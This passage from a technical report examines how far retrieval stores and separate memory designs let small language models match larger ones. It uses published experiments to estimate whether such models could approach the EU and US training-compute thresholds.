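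The explanation fits the table well, but the nine-bit minimum accounts for a flat trend only if models are already close to it. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with junk text suggest that models may be far above it. Developers may not have tried very hard to fit in more facts, because training on very obscure ones may not be worthwhile, as one commenter on the LessWrong post argued. In that case, a developer who cared about such facts could still fit more of them into a small model.

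The Densing Law's reference models have only 5 million to 800 million parameters, so the comparison relies on a fitted curve. A bigger problem for compute thresholds, which Sturb and LawrenceC raise, is that the law counts parameters and ignores training compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training an 80-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion. If developers have been training small models for longer and longer, some of the gain in density came from extra training compute, which a threshold would count. This report later discusses how far better methods reduce the compute itself.

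### Total and active parameters

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters count toward training compute, but the facts are spread across all the experts, including those inactive for a given token.

In Li's data on 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual accuracy better (R² of 0.67) than active parameters did (0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap is partly an artifact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range weakens the correlation. In the first version of Li's paper, the typical prediction error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

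Controlled experiments give firmer support. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts that used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and capacity per parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues added experts while holding active parameters fixed. Recall kept improving, both for a memorized phone book and for questions about the world, and roughly matched that of dense models with the same total size. Extra experts didn't help models find the shortest path through a network, but making a dense model wider did. The paper also proves that a one-layer model below a certain width can't solve some problems of this kind, however many experts it has. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily compressed small models, likewise suggests, as an inference, that stored capacity protects knowledge of what words mean.

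Even without retrieval, a mixture-of-experts model can store many facts relative to its training compute. Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold. Training a mixture-of-experts model with the same total but 20 billion active parameters on as many tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is one-twentieth as much and 18% of the threshold. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, the mixture-of-experts model can store about three-quarters as many facts as the dense one.

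If most of a mixture-of-experts model's facts are in experts that are idle at any given moment, moving those facts into a retrieval store saves a lot of memory but very little training compute. The store cuts training compute only if it lets the developer use fewer active parameters or fewer training tokens.

### From parameters to capability

Karpathy claims that most of a model's compression is memory work, but no study has put a percentage on this for a frontier model. The bits-per-parameter figures measure how much a model can store rather than how much it does store, and they come from models that learned little or nothing besides the test data. Li writes a model's parameters as the sum of a part for facts, a part for procedures and a part for language, but doesn't estimate the size of each part. It isn't clear that the parts can be separated, since the same parameter may belong to more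 than one.

Training a 111-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens to match it, the retrieval store would have to replace 93% of the larger model's parameters. To match a model that reaches 10^26 FLOP on those tokens, the store would have to replace 99.3%. Present evidence doesn't rule out either figure, but both would leave a very small share of the larger model's parameters for anything other than facts.

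Even a reliable percentage wouldn't directly show how much capability a model would lose without the parameters that store facts. A model that lost nine-tenths of its parameters, all of which stored facts, might do nearly as well as before on algebra but much worse at diagnosing an illness, where it has to notice which of many partly relevant facts applies. The tests described here also use the simplest kinds of facts, such as names, dates and places. Knowing a laboratory procedure well includes knowing which step tends to go wrong and how to recognize the failure, and nobody has measured how many parameters that knowledge takes.

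## Whether reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge

A small model with a retrieval store has to reason about facts it never memorized. How well it can do this depends on how closely reasoning and stored knowledge are tied inside a network. Some researchers have studied ordinary language models, measuring what each needs from training and testing whether they can damage one without damaging the other. Others have built models that keep many of their facts outside the main network from the start.

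### What each ability needs from training

Because training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* whether the best split depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and tested them on 19 datasets of factual questions and coding tasks. At each budget they looked for the model size with the lowest error. The best models for factual questions were larger than the standard recipe would give, and the best models for code were smaller and trained on more text.

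The training text might have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. The researchers therefore varied both shares widely, though only at the smallest budget, and factual questions still needed more parameters when the shares were equal. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code, which is close to Li's explanation of why newer models don't hold more obscure facts. They used code to stand in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, but it is an imperfect substitute.

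If the pattern holds for larger models, moving facts into a retrieval store would let a developer shrink the model but not the training text. The best plan might even use more text, which would offset some of the reduction in compute. Cutting a model's parameters to a tenth reduces training compute by 90% if the amount of text stays the same, but by 80% if the model trains on twice as many tokens.

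*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines what models learn from their training text. The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training data. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, they estimated each document's influence on the model's answer, meaning how much the answer's probability would change if training had omitted that document.

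The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for those questions tended to show a method instead. Documents with a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, whereas each factual question mostly relied on different documents.

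The mathematics was simple. The sample also left out most of the training data, so it could have missed influential documents containing the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but didn't rank among the most influential. On this evidence, a model learns to reason by seeing a method applied many times, and a store of worked answers wouldn't replace that training.

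Some of the practice can come from text that contains no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on the output of simple algorithms improves different reasoning skills depending on the algorithm. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training on such data first to make knowledge and reasoning less entangled. The model still trains on ordinary text afterwards, and the two kinds of data complement each other.

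In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice exams. They counted accuracy on immediate answers as knowledge and any improvement after step-by-step thinking as reasoning. Thinking added an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in psychology and sociology, and it lowered scores by 3.0 points in political science.

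Making models larger mostly improved their immediate answers. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen, accuracy on immediate answers rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from thinking rose by only 5.4. This supports the idea that extra parameters mainly add knowledge, but the method exaggerates the difference. A model whose immediate answers are right 80% of the time has few errors left for thinking to correct, and an immediate answer to an algebra problem may involve some calculation that the method counts as knowledge. Training can also improve reasoning without a change in size. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically to reason, gained 7.9 points from thinking, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

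### Removing what a model memorized

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested separation more directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by removing part of a trained model. They used curvature, which describes how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters move slightly in a given direction. Directions that many kinds of text rely on have high curvature on average, while those that matter only for a few memorized items look almost flat, because each item depends on a different direction and the effects mostly cancel out.

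The researchers estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They then deleted the directions with the lowest curvature from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and retested it. Some tests were closed-book, so the model had to answer from memory, and others were open-book, with the relevant text supplied.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
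|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model lost some of its facts but could still use facts it was given. This gap between closed-book and open-book questions is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a small model around a retrieval store. The losses were also greatest for rare facts. Accuracy on the largest city of a country barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

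The mathematics result doesn't fit a simple division between facts and reasoning. In one example, the edited model reasoned through a word problem about sheep exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized sums as it memorizes facts, or whether precise calculation depends on specialized parameters that few other tasks use. A calculator could make up for bad addition, but other skills may depend on similarly specialized parameters and have no such replacement.

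The experiment also left most closed-book ability in place, so it didn't produce a core free of facts. The model stayed the same size and became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers suggest that smaller models might be trained to specialize in reasoning, but they didn't try it.

### Models that look facts up in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models not to memorize certain facts in the first place. Their design, now called a limited-memory language model, works as follows:

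1. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, marks the specific facts in 1,000 documents. A fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769.
2. A model with 8 billion parameters learns from these examples and marks up the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The facts go into a database of 54.6 million entries.
3. The small model trains on the marked-up text, where a database query comes before each of these facts. Training ignores the model's errors on the values themselves, so it learns to write the query but has no incentive to memorize the answer.
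4. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query. Software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model continues its sentence.

The researchers had their models write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. A 382-million-parameter model with the database scored 31.9%. An otherwise identical model without it scored 14.0%, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. On five tests of general language understanding, the models with and without the database did equally well.

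The change made the model much more accurate on facts without weakening its grasp of language. But the language tests were only a sanity check, and models this small can do too little difficult reasoning to show much about whether the change damages it. Preparing the text also took a lot of compute compared with training the model. Just running 3 billion tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^9), or about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly as much as training the small model.

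*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written queries with vectors, which can express more than an entity and a relation. Its 360-million-parameter model predicted text better than models trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model this small is very unlikely to be more capable than Sonnet 4.5 overall. The result shows how much a lookup can raise a score on factual questions, but not how well the model reasons.

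### Apple's banks of parameters

A model can also keep its facts in a separate bank of parameters and load only the ones it needs. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Apple so that models could run on devices with little fast memory.

The researchers sorted 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the bottom. Each group has its own block of parameters, and broader topics have larger blocks. For each document, the system finds the matching group at each level and attaches those groups' blocks to a small "anchor" model. Training adjusts the anchor on every document but adjusts a block only on documents about its topic, so other material is less likely to overwrite the rare facts in that block.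 When a user asks a question, the system chooses blocks based on the question's text.

The researchers compared these models with versions that had a single, general-purpose block of the same size as the loaded ones:

| Anchor | Loaded parameters | Full bank | Specific knowledge, general block | Specific knowledge, matched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 35.7% | 40.3% |
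| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 51.3% | 54.9% |

On tests that depend more on common knowledge and reading, the matched blocks added less than a point. The bank did hold the facts. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of it cut the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements from 70% to 20%.

With its bank, the 160-million-parameter model scored about as well on specific knowledge as an ordinary model with 410 million parameters, which got 40.9%. But the small model trained on twice as many tokens, 2.2 trillion instead of 1.1 trillion. By the 6ND formula, it took about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and the ordinary one took about 2.7 × 10^21. Pouransari and colleagues put the overhead of training with a bank at up to 70%, which at the top of that range would erase the saving. The ordinary model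 also did better on common knowledge, scoring 52.3% against 48.7%. A shorter training run might have kept most of the benefit, since the researchers weren't trying to minimize training compute. But this experiment shows a large saving in the parameters a device has to load and little or none in training compute.

The researchers expect the anchor to capture general reasoning, but they left improving its reasoning to future work.

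### Engram and the cost of a lookup table

The Chinese company DeepSeek has tested the largest of these designs. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a table of learned vectors built into a mixture-of-experts model. At two of the model's 30 layers, the following happens for every token:

1. The software takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
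2. A fixed formula called a hash turns each of these short sequences into eight row numbers.
3. The model copies those 16 rows from the table and joins them into one vector.
4. A "gate" compares this vector with what the model has worked out from the rest of the text, and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. If the vector doesn't fit the context, the weight is close to 0.
5. The model adds the weighted vector to its working state and carries on as usual.

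The gate opens widest at the end of familiar names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way." An ordinary model has to reconstruct these from their parts. One analysis that Cheng and colleagues cite found that a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales."

The table adds many parameters but very little compute. An ordinary layer multiplies the model's working state by every active parameter, while a lookup only computes some row numbers and copies those rows. Copying 16 rows takes the same work whether the table has a thousand rows or a billion. During training, only the copied rows need adjusting. The gate and the steps around it use some compute, but that amount doesn't grow with the table either.

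The largest Engram model has 39.5 billion parameters, of which 18.5 billion are in the table and 3.8 billion are active for each token. Training it on 262 billion tokens took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have taken about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, ten times as much. The table also doesn't need expensive chips when the model runs. When Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in a computer's ordinary memory, the model slowed down by less than 3%.

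They compared four models with the same number of active parameters and the same training text:

| Test | Dense (4.1B) | Experts only (26.7B) | Experts and 5.7B table (26.7B) | Experts and 18.5B table (39.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| General reasoning (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

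Surprisingly, replacing some experts with a table improved general reasoning more than recall of trivia. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table takes over routine work from the early layers, which frees more of the network for harder problems. Representations at the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the model without the table. If this explanation is right, a model can reason better when it has less to remember, much as Karpathy suggested. But a retrieval store might not bring the same benefit, because it supplies whole passages that the model still has to process with its ordinary layers, whereas Engram supplies fragments of phrases at every token.

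The researchers also switched the table off in a trained model, which then kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Part of the drop may come from running the model without a table it was trained to use, but that wouldn't explain why factual scores fell so much more than reading scores. Merullo and colleagues found a similar gap between open-book and closed-book questions using a completely different method, which makes both results more convincing.

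In another experiment, the researchers held total and active parameters fixed and varied the split of inactive parameters between experts and the table. The best models had 20–25% of their inactive parameters in the table. Performance got worse as the table's share rose well beyond that, and the researchers conclude that "memory cannot replace computation" in that range.

The Engram model saved little training compute. It reached the final loss of the experts-only model after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a compute multiplier of about 1.09. In the earlier example, a small model would need a multiplier of 14 to match a model at the EU threshold. Engram's baseline was already a mixture of experts, which stores facts with little compute, so the table had less compute to save.

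### A reasoning model trained on 40 billion tokens

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, came closest to training a small reasoning core on its own. The model has a billion parameters and runs the same layers several times for each token, so it does more computation than its size suggests. The researchers trained it only on question-and-answer pairs, using 40 billion unique tokens with some repetition. Training took about 10^21 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and cost about $1,500.

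| Model | Training FLOP | Competition math (MATH) | School math (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 1.0 × 10^21 | 56.2 | 84.5 | 60.7 |
| Standard 1B model, same data | 1.0 × 10^21 | 48.4 | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 48.0 | 77.7 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10^23 | 40.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 34.2 | 53.0 | 64.5 |

HRM-Text beat much more expensive models at mathematics but trailed some of them on exam questions, which require more factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that a compact model can learn to reason without memorizing so much, while broad factual knowledge still depends on size and data. They propose pairing a core like HRM-Text with a retrieval store or a learned memory such as Engram, but they haven't built or tested that combination.

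The standard model in the table has no special architecture. Trained with the same data and compute as HRM-Text, it matched Llama 3.2 3B at competition math with less than a hundredth of Llama's compute. Most of the reduction in compute therefore seems to come from the training data and the question-and-answer format. Training only on questions and answers also prepares a model well for question-and-answer benchmarks, but less obviously for long, open-ended work, so the comparison may overstate how much general ability HRM-Text has for its compute.

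### What a model has to know in order to reason

None of these designs removes all knowledge from the main network. Zhao and colleagues keep general knowledge there, such as the fact that people have mothers and are born at some place and time, and move only specific facts to the database, such as who Napoleon's mother was and where and when he was born. Apple's anchor likewise keeps common knowledge. The experiments show that a model can do without many rare, specific facts in its main network, but they don't show that it can reason about a subject it knows nothing about.

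A model needs some knowledge to identify which details matter. Suppose a patient who takes a statin for high cholesterol complains of muscle pain, and their long medical record mentions that they now drink grapefruit juice every morning. Grapefruit slows the breakdown of some statins, and the resulting buildup can damage muscle. A model that lacks this information has no particular reason to search for grapefruit among hundreds of other details, even if its retrieval store contains an article on the interaction.

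Knowledge also helps a model write a query. Specialists often have their own name for a problem, and a search that uses the name will find better passages than one that describes the symptoms. Embedders reduce this difficulty, but they can't supply a concept that is missing from the question. The model then has to judge the passages that the search returns. Two sources may disagree, or one may be out of date or apply to a different case, and this won't always be clear from the passages.

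Some experiments support these concerns. Yang and colleagues found that thinking often made small models worse. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama abandoned 53% of its correct immediate answers after thinking about them, compared with 7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The two corrected wrong answers at much more similar rates, 29% and 38% respectively. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to knowledge, because a model that knows less brings more false claims into its reasoning. Small models may also be worse at following an argument, and the results are consistent with either explanation. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that small models given whole Wikipedia articles often had trouble using them and got distracted by irrelevant material.

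Defenders of separation can argue that the knowledge a model needs for noticing and searching is mostly common knowledge, which even small models learn fairly well, and that a model can read an introduction to a subject before it searches for details. This argument is good for everyday topics but weaker for specialized ones, where the background that experts take for granted may be rare in general text. A developer who cares about one field could train a small model on that field's textbooks, which would take little compute. Separation is therefore more plausible for a narrow specialist than for a small model meant to match a frontier model at everything.

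The evidence also comes from models far below the frontier. The largest model with a separate memory in these experiments, Engram's 39.5-billion-parameter version, used about 1/1,700 of the EU compute threshold. A model that loses stored facts might still handle reading comprehension and short logic problems but fail at month-long research projects.

### Where small models get their reasoning

Several of these small models relied on larger ones during training. GPT-4o marked the first facts for Zhao and colleagues, and an 8-billion-parameter model marked the rest. The training data for HRM-Text includes answers and worked solutions that other models wrote, although Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning traces. They didn't test how well HRM-Text would do without those answers and solutions.

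A small model can learn to reason from a large model's answers with little compute, but discovering how to reason without those answers may take much more. If so, a reasoning core couldn't get far ahead of the frontier models it learned from.

The distinction matters less for a compute threshold than for the science. HRM-Text used only open datasets, and under the EU's guidelines the synthetic parts of those datasets don't count toward a model's compute total. Its total would therefore stay close to 10^21 FLOP, however much compute went into the models that wrote some of its training data.

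## How far a retrieval store replaces training compute

The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would match a model at the EU's threshold only if its retrieval store improved it as much as multiplying its training compute by about 14. For the American threshold, the factor is about 139. Several research groups have measured this factor by testing the same models with and without a store. On broad exam questions, the best measurements give a factor of roughly 3 to 7, with the lowest figure for the largest model. A store helps far more on questions that ask for one obscure fact, but it adds only a few points on graduate-level science problems.

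### RETRO and Atlas

The claim that retrieval lets a small model match a much larger one dates back to at least 2021. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model with up to 7.5 billion parameters that works through text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, software finds similar chunks in a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens. Extra layers in the model then use those chunks, and the text that followed them in their original documents, to predict what comes next. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, RETRO did about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which had roughly 25 times as many parameters. The researchers estimated that retrieval helped about as much as a tenfold increase in model size, and they found that this benefit did not shrink as models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

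Text prediction tests can overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the database may contain a near-copy of the test passage. Borgeaud and colleagues checked for this and found that RETRO benefited more from such overlaps than ordinary models did, though copying didn't account for all of its advantage. On the Pile's mathematics problems, RETRO did no better than a model of about the same size without retrieval.

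The next year, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Atlas* that their 11-billion-parameter model beat Google's PaLM on Natural Questions, a test made up of real Google searches. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about 50 times as much compute to train. Two other large models of the time are a more useful comparison because they took about 14 times as much training compute as Atlas, the same as the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model and the EU threshold.

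| Model | Training FLOP | Natural Questions | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 11B, with retrieval | 3.5 × 10^22 | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| Gopher, 280B | 5.0 × 10^23 | 28.2% | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla, 70B | 5.0 × 10^23 | 35.5% | 67.5% |

On questions of fact, retrieval more than made up for the 14-fold difference, but Atlas scored about 20 points below Chinchilla on exams in 57 subjects. The test conditions probably favored Atlas, if anything, because its parameters were adjusted on a few sample questions, while the other models were only given samples in their input.

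### A store of 1.4 trillion tokens

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources. Unlike RETRO, their system used ordinary models and placed the three best passages in the input.

With the full store, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on trivia questions and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. With a store of fewer than 100 billion tokens, it already beat both the 13-billion-parameter version and the newer Llama 3 8B on these two tests when those larger models had no store. It gained only 3.5 points on MMLU and 2.8 on medical exam questions, and the store did not lift a smaller model above a larger one on either test.

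Shao and colleagues also compared models with and without a store at equal training compute, counting the compute used to embed the store, and the models with a store did better. They used snapshots of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in training. On trivia, Pythia with retrieval improved with compute about as efficiently as OLMo, even though OLMo had trained on more and better text. The researchers infer that models learn early in training to pick a stated answer out of a passage. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, OLMo benefited from a store, but Pythia stayed close to random guessing even with a store and 12 billion parameters. A store seems to help with exam questions only once a model is capable enough to use the retrieved text.

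### Retrieving from the training data

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurement for compute thresholds because it converts the benefit of retrieval into training compute. The researchers trained five dense models, with 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They took the training text from a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens, then turned the same collection into a retrieval store. Their search pipeline was close to the one in the earlier example system, and the largest model's training compute, 7.34 × 10^23 FLOP, was almost the same as the example model's.

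They calculated the compute multiplier as follows:

1. They tested the five models on MMLU without retrieval.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, which gives the expected accuracy for any amount of training compute C:

   accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀(2.48 × 10^22))))

The curve starts at 0.25, the score from guessing among four options, and levels off at 0.9407, which the researchers took from another study as the highest achievable accuracy. They then tested each model again with retrieval and found the value of C at which the curve reaches the new score. They divided that value by the compute they had used to train the model.

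The largest model scored 76.3% without retrieval and 81.9% with it. The curve reaches 81.9% at 2.11 × 10^24 FLOP, and dividing by 7.34 × 10^23 gives a multiplier of 2.88.

| Training FLOP | Without retrieval | With retrieval | FLOP to match without retrieval | Multiplier | Multiplier with both scores placed on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 2.98 × 10^22 | 5.28 | 7.8 |
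| 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 1.36 × 10^23 | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 3.34 × 10^23 | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 7.35 × 10^23 | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.11 × 10^24 | 2.88 | 4.0 |

The five multipliers average 4.86, and Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes less effective as models grow. The size of the decline depends on how one treats the curve's errors. The curve predicts 77.7% for the largest model without retrieval, but the model scored 76.3%, and the published method attributes that shortfall to retrieval. The last column, which isn't in the paper, avoids this by reading both scores from the curve. With this method, the multiplier falls at first and then levels off at about 4. Five training runs are too few to show which pattern is right.

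The store held more text than the smaller models had trained on, which might have given retrieval an unfair advantage. When the researchers cut each store to roughly the size of the model's training data, scores on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from retrieving text the models had already trained on.

They also checked whether the store contained the test questions. About 14% of the MMLU questions and 32% of the MATH-500 questions appeared in it. Removing the overlapping documents made little difference on MMLU. It reduced the benefit on MATH-500 more, but a clear improvement remained.

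Retrieval helped more in STEM subjects, where the multiplier averaged 6.16, than in the humanities, where it averaged 2.52. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, and that a longer input may give the model more room for processing as well as more facts. MMLU's questions may also contribute to the gap. A textbook definition or formula is enough to answer many of the science questions, but the humanities questions include many moral scenarios and legal cases that no single passage is likely to resolve.

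### The distance to the thresholds

With its store, the largest model performed on MMLU like a model trained with 2.11 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still about 5 times short of the EU's 10^25 and 47 times short of the American 10^26. The distance varies by subject:

| Subjects | Equivalent training FLOP with retrieval | Factor short of 10^25 | Factor short of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.11 × 10^24 | 4.7 | 47 |
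| STEM | 2.58 × 10^24 | 3.9 | 39 |
| Humanities | 1.14 × 10^24 | 8.8 | 88 |
| Social sciences | 1.63 × 10^24 | 6.1 | 61 |
| Other | 4.76 × 10^24 | 2.1 | 21 |

The "other" group, which covers health, business and general knowledge, comes closest, at nearly half the EU threshold.

If the multiplier stayed at 2.88, a model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP could use a store to match one trained with 10^25. At 15 trillion training tokens, that model would have about 39 billion active parameters. Matching a 10^26 model would take about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the EU threshold. On exam questions, then, a store could make up for staying under a threshold only for fairly large models, whose training compute is within a factor of about three of it. The tiny reasoning cores that Karpathy and Altman described are too far below the thresholds for a store to make up the difference.

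The gap widens again if the developer of the larger model adds the same store.

### Adding a store to Llama 3.1 8B

Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of parameters as the earlier example model and was trained on about as much text. They first added retrieval and reranking, then had the model answer each question several times with varied selections of passages and took the most common answer.

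| Test | Model alone | With retrieval and reranking | With repeated attempts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 1.5% | 74.0% | Not tested |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 71.6% | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 48.7% | 56.8% | 64.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6% | 34.8% | 36.8% |

With the store, a model that could recall almost none of the obscure facts answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that non-experts can't answer them even with full web access. Random guessing scores 25%. Even with every method combined, the model gained only 6.2 points on GPQA.

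On MMLU, the full set of methods gave a multiplier of 11.1, which looks close to the required 14. But repeated attempts without any retrieval already gave 2.1, and the developer of a larger model could use them too. The factor of 11.1 also can't be applied directly to the compute that Meta spent on training. Meta trained this model on far more text than is efficient for its size, which makes a small model better but uses compute that would have achieved more in a larger one. On the curve, the model's unaided score corresponds to only about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of what its training took. With all the methods, it reaches about 2.3 × 10^24, still more than 4 times short of the EU threshold. (The placement is rough because Llama reasoned step by step before answering.)

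A direct comparison with a larger model gives a similar result. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words that runs on a single machine with 456 gigabytes of memory. They reduced it to that size by discarding about four-fifths of the raw web text as low quality, then added textbooks, academic papers, mathematics and other sources. A fast, approximate search finds candidate passages, and a slower search with a better embedder picks the final ones. Llama 3.1 8B did better with CompactDS than with Google Search.

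| Test | 8B alone | 8B with store | 70B alone | 70B with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder exam questions (MMLU Pro) | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Competition math (MATH) | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| Graduate-level physics (GPQA) | 26.7% | 29.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Average of all tests | 48.3% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 71.2% |

The store closed about three-quarters of the gap to the larger model on MMLU Pro, a third of it on competition math and 7% on physics. Training a 70-billion-parameter model like the larger one on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Even with its store, the small model was well behind the larger one. Some of the gap may be due to the larger model being the newer Llama 3.3, rather than to its size.

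Lyu and colleagues also estimated how much better retrieval could get. For each question, they took 100 retrieved passages and used the correct answer to choose the three that made the model most likely to give it. With these passages, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on the exam questions, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. This suggests that the store often contains useful text that the search misses or the model doesn't use. But the score overstates what better search could achieve, because some of the chosen passages may have nudged the model towards the right option by chance.

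### The size of the store

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied how the benefit of a store depends on the model using it. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. From the results on nine tests, they fitted a formula with three variables:

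L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r)

L measures error and falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The numbers of parameters (n), training tokens (d) and tokens in the store (r) are in billions, and s is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test.

The first three terms describe the model without a store. Error falls as the model or its training text grows, but never below L₀. The last term is the error the store removes. It grows with the logarithm of the store's size, so each doubling of a large store reduces error by roughly the same amount. If δ is positive, smaller models benefit more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per parameter benefit more. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. On results it hadn't been fitted to, the formula's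 predictions were off by an average of 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a version in which every model benefits equally.

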